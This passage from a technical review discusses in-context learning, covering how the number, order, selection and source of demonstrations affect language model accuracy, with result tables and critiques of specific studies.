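| Banking77 | 77 | 27.4 | 750 | 20,600 | 88.1 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 22.3 | 1,000 | 22,300 | 89.3 |

Going from 10 demonstrations to 1,000 raised this model's accuracy by 36.8 points on average. Tasks with many labels kept improving for longest, partly because a small set of demonstrations can't include every label. If the 151 labels in Clinic-150 are equally common, 100 random demonstrations include about half of them and 500 include 96%. When Bertsch and colleagues removed half the labels from Banking77 and Clinic-150, the models needed fewer demonstrations. The effect was inconsistent on datasets with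 fewer labels, so the number of labels is only part of the explanation.

The models could output only valid labels in these tests, so the gains did not come from avoiding invalid answers. Bertsch and colleagues think that a larger set helps mainly by giving the model a better chance of finding a demonstration similar to the question. To test this, they changed the attention mechanism so that each demonstration could draw on only a limited group of others, while the question could still draw on all of them. On Banking77, groups of about 50 were enough to recover 95% of normal performance, so the model evidently didn't need to compare every demonstration with every other one.

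They also tested whether models could find a single item in a long prompt by asking questions that already appeared among the demonstrations. With 250 demonstrations, the two long-context versions of Llama 2 gave the right label about 98% to 99% of the time, slightly more often than with ten. Dilution was not a serious problem when one demonstration contained the answer, but it may matter more when a model has to combine many of them. According to AdapShot, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that models handled 64,000 tokens when similar examples were enough, but some got worse at 16,000 when the task required all the examples.

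Stronger models may need fewer demonstrations. Bertsch and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B levelled off early on Clinic-150, though they ran this test only once per shot count. Part of the models' gain came from producing fewer invalid labels, since the test allowed any output. But on TREC-fine, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (*Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, 2025) found that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash were still improving between 150 and 200 random demonstrations.

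### Many worked solutions

Results from classification don't carry over neatly to reasoning tasks. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, used up to 128 demonstrations with written reasoning. Models without built-in reasoning, including Llama 3.3 70B, gave unstable results and often got worse as k grew. Reasoning models generally improved. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of them on problems from MATH and on DetectiveQA, which asks questions about detective stories:

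| Model | Task | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | DetectiveQA | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | Number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | Geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | DetectiveQA | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |

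Chung and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' improvement on mathematics as nearly steady, but Qwen3 14B gained nothing between 16 and 64 demonstrations and then jumped at 128. GPT-5.2 improved steadily only on DetectiveQA. Judging from the percentages, this test has 154 questions, so GPT-5.2's gain from 16 to 128 demonstrations would be just eight more correct answers.

To check whether the reasoning in the demonstrations mattered, the researchers replaced every solution with a copy of the first one and kept the questions and final answers. This lowered geometry scores at k = 128, which they take as evidence that models learn procedures from the demonstrations. But Qwen3 8B still rose from 57.6% at k = 16 to 65.8% at k = 128 with the copied solutions, compared with 67.0% with the original ones, so most of its gain did not depend on reasoning that matched the questions. Qwen3 14B kept about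 half of its gain.

These figures start at 16 demonstrations, so they don't conflict with the drop in reasoning models' AIME scores with one to three. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) also found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse on GPQA Diamond with each increase in the number of demonstrations, whether they contained bare answers, short solutions or long ones.

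### The cost of a long prompt

Worked solutions are much longer than labelled sentences. Chung and colleagues estimate that a geometry demonstration can be about 30 times as long as one from Banking77. At roughly 820 tokens each, 128 geometry demonstrations take up about 105,000 tokens, which is enough space for more than 3,800 Banking77 demonstrations.

The computation also depends on whether every question uses the same demonstrations. With a fixed set, the evaluator can process the demonstrations once and store the result, a technique called caching. Golchin and colleagues compare the cost of attention in the two cases. Without caching it grows with n², where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. With c cached tokens and t new ones, it grows with

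ct + t²

With 1,000 Banking77 demonstrations (27,400 tokens) and a 27-token question, attention without caching processes about 750 million token pairs (n²). Caching the demonstrations reduces this to about 740,000, roughly a thousandth as many. Redrawing the demonstrations for every question eliminates this reduction.

A person with 1,000 labelled examples could also fine-tune a model on them. Bertsch and colleagues found that fine-tuning with far more examples than fit in the prompt usually gave the best accuracy. On Clinic-150, however, fine-tuning never beat prompting with the same number of examples. Because a fine-tuned model can use a short prompt, it is much cheaper to run, and Bertsch and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on 4,096 examples may be better than prompting with 1,000 when running costs matter most.

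### Five models and up to eight demonstrations

At the other end of the scale, Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, tested five instruction-tuned models on 200 articles from AG News, a dataset with four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. They used macro F1, which gives each topic a score from 0 to 1 based on missed articles and false alarms, then averages the four:

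| Model | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

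The best k ranged from 0 to 8. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that no shot count suits every model and that a model's size doesn't predict the best one. For Gemini and GPT-4o-mini, the gain from the best k over zero-shot was too small to be statistically significant with 200 articles. The largest changes in the Llama models' scores are far too large to be explained by the choice of test articles.

Those changes could still come from which demonstrations were used rather than how many. Each k had just one demonstration set, and the significance tests account only for chance differences between test articles. The drop from 0.907 to 0.635 shows that Llama 3.3 70B did worse with that particular pair of demonstrations, not that it would do worse with two demonstrations in general. Dwivedi and Soni acknowledge that their scores come from "one particular prompt realization".

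The label balance also changed with the number of demonstrations. One, two or three demonstrations can't cover four topics, and five must repeat at least one. Of the nonzero counts tested, only eight could cover the topics equally, since the study didn't test four. Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two demonstrations and partly recovered with five and eight, as you'd expect if missing topics were the problem. Dwivedi and Soni instead propose that a few demonstrations make the model deliberate too much and that more of them restore short answers. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

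Llama 4 Scout's scores rise and fall as the number of demonstrations increases, and the researchers suspect that the model was reacting to particular demonstrations. They attribute the collapse of Llama 3.1 8B at k = 8 to the longer prompt overwhelming its capacity, but this seems unlikely because eight short news items take up very little of the model's 128,000-token window.

The curve for Llama 3.3 70B also depends on how the scoring program extracts labels from the model's answers. The first version of the program scored the model 0.256 at k = 5, and the corrected version scored it 0.785. The correction moved the lowest point of the curve from k = 5 to k = 2. According to the paper, the first version missed labels inside longer sentences. But the code printed in the paper searches the whole output for a label, and would have accepted the paper's own example of a missed answer. This discrepancy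 needs to be resolved before anyone relies on the curve.

### Separating the number from the examples

Using a new demonstration set for each k can make chance differences between sets look like an effect of k. Suppose again that accuracy varies between random sets with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if k has no effect, the difference in accuracy between two independent sets has a standard deviation of 4 × √2, or about 5.7 points.

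Nested sets reduce this problem. The evaluator shuffles the demonstration pool once and uses the first two examples for k = 2, the first four for k = 4, and so on. Each increase then adds examples without replacing the earlier ones. A single shuffle isn't enough, because its third example might happen to be misleading. The evaluator should repeat the procedure with m shuffles and average the change within each one:

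Δ = (1/m) · Σⱼ [S(M, Dⱼ,ₗ, T) − S(M, Dⱼ,ₖ, T)]

Here Dⱼ,ₖ contains the first k examples of shuffle j, and l is the larger shot count. Averaging over ten shuffles reduces the noise from 5.7 points to 1.8, and often further because the nested sets share examples. Bertsch and colleagues used this design with ten shuffles for their main results. For AG News, an evaluator could also arrange each shuffle in blocks of one article per topic and test k = 4, 8 and 12 to keep the labels balanced.

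Some current work already uses repeated draws. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages scores at k = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 over three draws and includes error bands on its GSM8K curves. It also checks that every prompt fits in the context window, because the software might otherwise cut off part of the prompt and make a large k look harmful.

Nested sets don't separate the number of demonstrations from the length of the prompt. *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), which tests whether models can analyse measurements from physics, uses examples that fill about 100,000 tokens. It could not study the number of examples separately, because adding more meant either a longer prompt or less detailed data. ThinkLog separates the two more cleanly. It varies the length of the reasoning in one experiment, then caps the reasoning at 100 tokens and varies the number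 of demonstrations in another.

### The same demonstrations can help one model and hurt another

Even a carefully measured curve may apply only to one model and task. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models improve with demonstrations on both GSM8K and MedCalc, but their results are more mixed. Of the eight models, four improved on GSM8K and six improved on MedCalc, while the rest got worse. Only Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both. The other six improved on one benchmark and got worse on the other, so a model's response to demonstrations on arithmetic did not reliably predict its response on clinical calculations.

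The number of demonstrations also differed, with eight for GSM8K and apparently one for MedCalc. The scoring may matter too, since a question counted as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. Demonstrations might make the attempts more alike, which could lower this score even if the typical attempt got no worse.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, also found that demonstrations can raise or lower accuracy, with k fixed at 3. They gave three small instruction-tuned models random worked examples from a pool of successful solutions and ran every test five times. On 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 77.9% for Gemma 4 but fell from 87.5% to 68.1% for Ministral 3. Across the three models and five benchmarks, the examples raised the average score in seven cases and lowered it in eight, compared with a zero-shot prompt.

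Other recent tests of instruction-tuned models found little benefit. In *TEMPER* (2026), average GSM8K accuracy fell from 80.9% without worked examples to 74.9% with eight, possibly because the simple examples constrained the models' reasoning. *FEWMMBENCH* (Dogan, Kesen and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on questions about images and found that four to eight demonstrations gave the instruction-tuned ones little benefit or made them worse.

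Strong models can still gain a lot from demonstrations when the task is unfamiliar and they answer with little or no reasoning. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus on tracking positions in a network of fruit names, with reasoning switched off or set to low. The models improved substantially with demonstrations, and GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy when given 32.

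## How much does the choice and order of demonstrations matter?

In early experiments, changing only the order of the demonstrations could move accuracy by almost 40 points. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four demonstrations from SST-2, the film review dataset, and tried every order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. With only two demonstrations, the model scored 88.5% when the negative review came before the positive one and 51.3% when the order was reversed.

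### Why order changes the answers

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this to two biases: majority-label bias, a tendency to give the label that appears most often in the prompt, and recency bias, a tendency to give the label that appears near the end. The two can conflict, and recency bias can be stronger. After three positive demonstrations and then one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test sentences negative.

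The same thing happened when the model wrote its own answers. On the factual recall test LAMA, half of its answers repeated one of the four answers in the prompt, although only a quarter should have. It overused the last demonstration's answer about twice as much as the first one's.

A third bias, toward labels that are common words, comes from training. It led the model to predict "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, a balanced set of encyclopedia entries.

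These biases shift the label probabilities, but the model may still be able to tell good reviews from bad ones. With one prompt, for example, it labeled far too many sentences positive, but raising the probability threshold for "positive" from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy on the validation set.

### Calibration

Finding that threshold normally takes labelled data. Zhao and colleagues estimate it without any, using a method called contextual calibration:

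1. Keep the prompt but replace the test item with text that has no content, such as "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label. In their example, "positive" got 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "negative".
3. For each real test item, divide each label's probability by the one recorded for it.
4. Choose the label with the larger result.

Suppose a review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative". Dividing by the probabilities for a content-free input gives 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". This effectively raises the threshold for answering "positive" from 50% to 61.8%. In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities over three content-free inputs.

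With four demonstrations, calibration raised the small GPT-3's average on SST-2 from 59.1% to 79.9%. On AG News, the largest GPT-3's average rose from 61.0% to 85.9%, and the standard deviation between demonstration sets fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. Calibration didn't always make scores more stable. On the question-sorting dataset TREC, the small model's average rose by 13 points, but its standard deviation also grew slightly.

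The method needs the label probabilities, so it can't be used with a model that returns only text. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), it can also estimate the bias incorrectly when the inputs contain several sentences. One later method replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's texts.

### Do good orders transfer between models?

A demonstration order that works well for one model may work poorly for another. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four SST-2 demonstrations. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next smaller version. The rank correlation of the orders between the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 was only 0.05. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the largest model did well on SST-2 with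 almost any order, so small chance differences could have changed the ranking. The effects of label patterns, such as alternating positive and negative, didn't transfer between models either.

Lu and colleagues also found that most bad orders made the model give one label far too often. They used this to choose an order without extra labelled data, which keeps the evaluation truly few-shot. The model first writes new example inputs, and the researchers discard any labels it adds. They then run every order on these inputs and choose the one with the highest entropy:

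entropy = −Σ p(label) · log p(label)

Here p(label) is the share of inputs that receive each label. With two labels, an even split gives 0.69 and a 90–10 split gives 0.33. This rule raised the larger GPT-2's average on SST-2 from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the best orders averaged 86.1%. It should work less well if one label really is much more common than the others.

### How large are order effects in newer models?

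The order of demonstrations still matters, but less than it used to. *Order Matters* tested ten demonstration sets in ten orders each and found an average standard deviation of 2.0 points between orders of the same set and 2.3 points between sets in the same order. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2.0 points corresponds to a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst. Some of this variation is noise from the 500 test items. If two orders typically give different results (one right, one wrong) on 10% of the questions, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 1 point.

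The classification prompts in this study had two demonstrations per label, so majority-label bias could not add to the variation. Order and selection mattered equally on AG News (2.7 points each), but selection mattered more on GSM8K (2.2 points, versus 1.4 for order). OpenAI's GPT-5 nano was slightly more sensitive to order than to selection.

More demonstrations may make order matter less on some tasks and more on others. Chung and colleagues tested five random orders of the same set of demonstrations. As the set grew, scores stayed stable across orders on classification tasks but varied more on reasoning tasks, where the demonstrations were worked solutions. Models from 2026 are also sensitive to the order of the items they process. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), where each input contained many items, more than half of the models did worst when items with the most common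 label were in the middle.

### Random and label-balanced sets

Random selection is the usual baseline. It needs only k labelled examples and no computation. Label-balanced selection draws the same number of examples for each label, which avoids the unbalanced sets that small random draws often produce but requires a few more labelled examples to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues found that prompts with unbalanced labels produced heavily unbalanced answers, which is a good reason to balance the labels. But they did not measure how much balancing helps on average compared with random selection. Balancing also doesn't remove recency bias, since a model shown two positives followed by two negatives still leaned strongly towards "negative".

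### Nearest neighbours

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, chose different demonstrations for each test question. They used a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to convert all the training questions and the test question. They then chose the k training questions whose numbers were closest to those of the test question.

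Using the nearest neighbours of each test question as demonstrations requires a large pool of labelled examples. For Natural Questions, the pool had 79,000 examples, and each prompt used 64 of them. GPT-3 answered 28.6% of the test questions correctly with random demonstrations, 40.0% with nearest neighbours from a general encoder, and 41.6% with an encoder trained to judge sentence similarity. Larger pools increased the benefit of nearest neighbours but made little difference to random selection. On TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 59.2% with random demonstrations, 57.5% with the general encoder, and 62.4% with the similarity encoder.

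Near-copies in the training split probably explain part of the gain on Natural Questions, because returning the answer to the most similar training question scored 24.0%. But similar questions can also show GPT-3 what kind of answer to give. When the test question asked where the Dewey decimal system came from, GPT-3 answered with the Library of Congress after seeing random demonstrations. It correctly answered "Melvil Dewey" when the demonstrations were nearest neighbours, which included a question about where the name Jack Russell came from, answered with a person's name.

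Nearest neighbours can also do worse than random examples. *Training-Free Long-Context Scaling of Large Language Models* (2024) compared the closest, random and least similar demonstrations on two sets of questions about long documents. A 7-billion-parameter model scored lowest with the closest demonstrations on both sets, by about 1 to 2 points.

### Diverse coverage

Nearest-neighbour search assumes that someone has already labelled thousands of examples. Su, Kasai and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners*, started with unlabelled examples and asked which ones were worth labelling. Their method, vote-k, links each example to its 150 nearest neighbours and gives every candidate u the score

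score(u) = Σ 10^(−c(v))

The sum runs over the unchosen examples v that have u among their neighbours, and c(v) is the number of v's neighbours already chosen. Each chosen neighbour divides v's vote by ten, so a candidate u scores highly if it resembles many examples that have no chosen neighbours.

The researchers use the first tenth of the labelling budget to label the highest-scoring examples. The language model then answers the remaining examples using these as demonstrations, and the researchers group the remaining examples by how confident the model was. They skip the most confident groups, where more labels would probably help the model little, and label the highest-scoring example from each of the others.

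When 18 examples were labelled, all of which fit in the prompt, choosing them with vote-k scored 5.8 points higher than choosing them at random, averaged over ten datasets. When 100 were labelled and nearest-neighbour search picked the demonstrations from among them, the gain was 5.2 points. On six of the datasets, 18 examples chosen with vote-k beat 100 random ones. Most of these tests used GPT-J, a 2021 model that scored close to chance on some of the tasks.

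### Learned retrieval

Two texts can look alike without one being useful for answering the other. Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*, therefore trained a retriever on evidence of what helped a language model:

1. For each training example, find 50 candidate demonstrations whose answers share words with its answer.
2. Put each candidate in a prompt and record the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.
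3. Label the five best candidates as good demonstrations and the five worst as bad.
4. Train an encoder for questions and another for demonstrations, so that questions end up close to good demonstrations and far from bad ones.

At test time, the search works as before but uses these encoders. Two of the datasets had about 44,000 labelled training examples, and scoring 50 candidates for each takes some 2.2 million model calls. These are the percentages of correct outputs from GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model:

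| Selection rule | BREAK | MTOP | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Nearest neighbours (sentence encoder) | 21.6 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| Most shared words (BM25) | 26.0 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| Learned retriever | 31.9 | 64.2 | 54.3 |

BM25, a standard search formula that gives rare words more weight, achieves most of the improvement without any training. The gains are so large because the model has to translate sentences into a formal notation in these tasks. In MTOP, "call Zoey's wife" becomes a nested expression with codes such as CREATE_CALL and TYPE_RELATION, which a model can't guess. A random demonstration about the weather won't contain these codes, but one about calling somebody's brother probably will.

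*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) notes that trained retrievers are resource-intensive and usually need retraining for a new task or model. However, Rubin and colleagues got similar gains when they used GPT-Neo to score the candidate demonstrations and gave the chosen ones to larger models, including GPT-3.

Another option is to choose the demonstrations that make the test question least surprising to the model. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) describes a version that first shortlists demonstrations by nearest-neighbour search. Rubin and colleagues tried a related rule on 200 random candidates per question. Their rule scored 7.7%, 18.1% and 11.1% on the three datasets, better than random selection but far below BM25.

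### Searching over whole sets

Most of the rules above for choosing among labelled examples score each one separately, so they may fill a prompt with examples that show the same thing. Purohit and colleagues instead compare whole sets, using a procedure called CASE. They divide the training examples into five clusters and form each set by taking one example from each cluster. CASE keeps ten leading sets and five challengers. In each round, it tests one set on 20 labelled validation questions, updates its estimates for all the others, and promotes a challenger if it now looks better than the weakest leader. It stops when no challenger has a realistic chance of overtaking a leader.

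The estimate for an untested set is a sum over its demonstrations:

estimated score = Σ αᵢ · simᵢ

simᵢ is demonstration i's average similarity to the validation questions, and αᵢ is a weight that CASE learns from the tests. The formula adds each demonstration's contribution separately, so it counts two demonstrations in full even when they duplicate each other. Only the tests can reveal this duplication, although drawing demonstrations from different clusters makes it less likely.

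The search took 480 model calls for GSM8K and 1,420 for TabMWP, a set of mathematics problems with tables. These are the accuracies of GPT-3.5-turbo with five demonstrations:

| Dataset | Random | Hand-picked | Nearest neighbours | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 67.8 | 73.5 | 53.1 | 79.9 |
| AquaRat (algebra) | 49.8 | 44.9 | 52.8 | 54.7 |
| TabMWP (tables) | 55.9 | 71.2 | 78.0 | 83.4 |
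| FinQA (financial reports) | 53.7 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 59.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions) | 81.0 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |

CASE gained between 3.5 and 27.5 points over random selection. The nearest-neighbour score of 53.1% on GSM8K may partly reflect how the answers were generated. Taking a majority vote over several answers raised it to 80.2%, so the model could often solve these problems with the same demonstrations. The settings also penalised repeated words, which can cause errors in arithmetic because a solution often has to repeat the same numbers.

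The sets in the CASE column came from searches with Mistral 7B, a smaller model. When used with GPT-3.5-turbo, sets found with Llama 2 7B also beat random selection on every dataset. Good sets can therefore transfer between models, even though Lu and colleagues found that good orders did not. This may be because a clear worked solution helps many models, while position biases differ from model to model.

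*Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) searches for a set of demonstrations separately for each question. It draws random sets, uses a trained predictor to judge whether each will lead to a correct answer, and stops at the first one that passes. If none passes within the budget, it uses a random set.

### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

A demonstration is informative if it narrows down what the task is. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris, with the United States as the query. The rule could be "name the capital" or "name the largest city", so both Washington and New York would fit. Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fit only the largest-city rule.

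They tested the idea on two tasks, naming a sport for a country and a person for a company. Each task had a pool of ten ambiguous demonstrations, which fitted several rules, and a pool of ten identifying ones, which pointed to a single rule. The test questions came from the same list in both cases. These are the accuracies in percent for two Qwen models, with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters:

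| Task | k | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | 2 | 26.5 | 42.1 | 12.2 | 17.6 |
| Sport | 4 | 26.7 | 54.2 | 15.1 | 41.0 |
| Sport | 8 | 20.2 | 60.2 | 16.4 | 55.9 |
| Person | 2 | 71.3 | 94.0 | 73.5 | 90.8 |
| Person | 4 | 70.8 | 93.1 | 77.5 | 95.0 |
| Person | 8 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 99.0 |

Identifying demonstrations did better than ambiguous ones in all 12 comparisons. On the sport task, two identifying demonstrations beat eight ambiguous ones with both models. The gap grew with the number of demonstrations only on the sport task, although Tong and colleagues say it generally does. On the person task, it stayed at about 17 points for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one.

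Their theory treats the model's prediction as an average over possible rules:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | question, rule) · p(rule | prompt)

Suppose a model starts with an 80% probability for the rule "capital" and 20% for the rule "largest city" (invented figures). Tokyo fits both rules equally well, so Japan → Tokyo leaves these probabilities unchanged, as would eight such examples. If Australia → Sydney has a 99% chance of appearing under "largest city" and a 1% chance under "capital", seeing it once raises the probability of "largest city" from 20% to 96%.

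This is also why similarity alone is a poor way to choose demonstrations. Similarity search usually compares inputs, but how much a demonstration narrows down the rule also depends on its label. For a question about the United States, the search might return United Kingdom → London, which fits both rules, instead of Turkey → Istanbul, which fits only one. Similar examples work well when they happen to supply missing information, such as the codes in MTOP.

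Tong and colleagues did not vary similarity, so they haven't directly shown that informative examples beat similar ones. Each pool had only ten examples, so the pools may also have differed in other ways, such as how well the models knew the countries. Informativeness is still a good explanation because it accounts for both why similarity search helped so much on MTOP and why the larger model did no better with eight ambiguous demonstrations than with two. The smaller model improved somewhat with more ambiguous demonstrations, so those demonstrations probably carried some information.

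### Does selection still pay with long prompts?

The advantage of careful selection usually shrinks as prompts get longer. Bertsch and colleagues found that similarity search far outperformed random selection with few demonstrations, but the gap narrowed as they added more. On tasks where the model had to write text, similarity search sometimes did worse. The gap narrows partly because the search runs out of close matches. When Golchin and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on detailed TREC labels, similarity search gained almost nothing beyond 50 demonstrations, while random selection was still improving at 200. Random selection roughly caught up on three other datasets, which covered logical inference, arithmetic and choosing software tools.

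Golchin and colleagues therefore combine the two. They cache a large random set, which opens every prompt, and add the 20 nearest neighbours of each question. With c cached tokens, s tokens of similar demonstrations and t tokens in the question, the cost of attention grows with

c(s + t) + (s + t)²

If the question and each of 200 demonstrations are 27 tokens long, choosing all 200 demonstrations by similarity means processing about 29 million token pairs per question. The combined method needs about 3 million, and a fully cached random set needs about 0.15 million. The combined method consistently beat random selection and matched or beat the best alternative, but it processes about 20 times as many token pairs as the cached random set.

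*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024), which covers 18 datasets, argues that researchers should now focus less on choosing demonstrations and more on making full use of the context window. Other results suggest that selection can still help. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) uses a small model to choose one large set of demonstrations for all questions, and reports that this set beats random selection on larger models. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, similarity search beat random selection at almost every shot count, and in one set of tests its lead remained substantial even with many demonstrations.

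### Does it still pay with strong models?

For strong models, the benefit of better selection depends on how much they need the demonstrations. On school mathematics, Cheng and colleagues tried seven selection methods and found that few-shot prompts rarely beat zero-shot ones, so better selection could add little. Yet the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 40 points higher on the sport task with eight demonstrations that identified the rule than with eight ambiguous ones. The instruction asked only for the name of a sport, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples. Stating the rule in the instruction might remove much of that gap, but Tong and colleagues did not test this.

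## Do demonstrations from one dataset work on another?

Demonstrations from one dataset can raise or lower a model's scores on another, compared with using no demonstrations. Most few-shot evaluations don't test this, because they take the demonstrations and the test questions from the same dataset.

### Three kinds of move

Suppose an evaluator has found five restaurant reviews that work well as demonstrations. There are three kinds of new question to try them on:

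- more restaurant reviews from the same dataset
- film reviews from another dataset, which also need the label "positive" or "negative"
- questions from a different task, such as sorting news articles by topic

Taking demonstrations from a dataset's training split and scoring on its test split measures only how well they work on new examples from the same dataset. The two splits usually share their sources, annotators and label names. If the demonstrations are product reviews, for example, a good test score is therefore weak evidence that they will work on film reviews and even weaker evidence that they will work on news.

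*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and label the same. Using restaurant-review demonstrations on film reviews may not fit that description, because a film dataset could easily add a "neutral" label, or count lukewarm reviews as negative when the restaurant dataset counts them as positive. The demonstrations would then teach the wrong rule for some reviews, even though all their labels are correct.

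Reusing demonstrations on a new dataset is also different from reusing the method with new demonstrations. An evaluator who draws five new demonstrations from the film dataset learns whether few-shot prompting works there, but not whether demonstrations from the restaurant reviews would have worked. According to *Towards Effective In-context Cross-domain Knowledge Transfer via Domain-invariant-neurons-based Retrieval* (2026), research on how in-context learning handles distribution shift typically assumes that demonstrations from the new domain are available.

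### Commonsense demonstrations on mathematics problems

Kojima and colleagues ran a small test of moving demonstrations to a different task. They gave text-davinci-002 worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and tested it on two mathematics datasets. AQUA-RAT is also multiple-choice, while MultiArith requires a number. These are the accuracies in percent:

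| Prompt | AQUA-RAT | MultiArith |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| CommonsenseQA demonstrations | 31.9 | 27.0 |
| No demonstrations, but "Let's think step by step" | 33.5 | 78.7 |
| Demonstrations written for the task | 39.0 | 88.2 |

The borrowed demonstrations added almost the same number of points to both scores, 9.5 and 9.3. The datasets differ only when these gains are compared with what the task's own demonstrations added:

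share of gain kept = (borrowed − zero-shot) / (own − zero-shot)

This comes to 57% for AQUA-RAT and 13% for MultiArith. Kojima and colleagues take the contrast as support for a view they attribute to Min and colleagues, that models mostly use demonstrations to infer the format. That is plausible, since every CommonsenseQA demonstration ends by choosing a letter, which AQUA-RAT requires but which doesn't help on MultiArith.

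But with only two pairs of datasets, we can't tell the effect of format from the effects of their other differences. No prompt raised the AQUA-RAT score by more than 17 points, while MultiArith had 70 points to gain, so a similar gain looks large on AQUA-RAT and small on MultiArith. AQUA-RAT's test set also has only 254 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 3 points. A better experiment would change only the format, by adding five answer options to each MultiArith problem and testing the original and multiple-choice versions with the same borrowed demonstrations.

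The choice of baseline also matters. On both datasets, the borrowed demonstrations did worse than simply asking the model to think step by step. The difference is only four questions on AQUA-RAT but more than 50 points on MultiArith. The CommonsenseQA demonstrations included written reasoning, so a lack of reasoning in the prompt can't explain the worse results.

### The same task in another dataset

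Tang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon reviews in six languages. The task stayed the same, but the demonstrations and the test reviews were in different languages. These are the accuracies with randomly chosen demonstrations:

| Test language | Zero-shot | Best source language | Worst source language |
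|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.0 | 77.4 (German) | 41.8 (Chinese) |
| French | 89.6 | 91.8 (German, Japanese) | 65.6 (English) |
| German | 87.4 | 93.0 (French) | 76.8 (English) |
| Spanish | 91.6 | 93.8 (German, English) | 91.6 (Japanese) |
| Japanese | 40.6 | 49.0 (German) | 27.8 (English) |
| Chinese | 30.8 | 49.0 (German) | 32.0 (French) |

Chinese demonstrations lowered the model's score on English reviews by 34 points, but demonstrations in any of the other languages raised its score on Chinese reviews. Tang and colleagues attribute the variation to how closely related the languages are. Their results don't fit this explanation well, because on English reviews the model scored 76.8% with Japanese demonstrations and only 42.8% with Spanish ones, even though Spanish is more closely related to English. German demonstrations worked best, or tied for best, on all five other languages,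 so something about those particular demonstrations, such as their balance of labels, may have mattered more.

The same study also tested demonstrations from other subjects on Financial-Phrasebank, where the model labels sentences from financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The model scored 78.4% without demonstrations, 75.4% with film review sentences from SST-2, and 85.4% with school science questions from ARC-Easy. SST-2 was the worse source even though its task is more similar. One possible reason is that SST-2 has no neutral label, so the model may infer from its demonstrations that there are only two possible answers. With 500 test items, the 3-point loss could be chance, but the 10-point gap between the two sources is too large to be chance.

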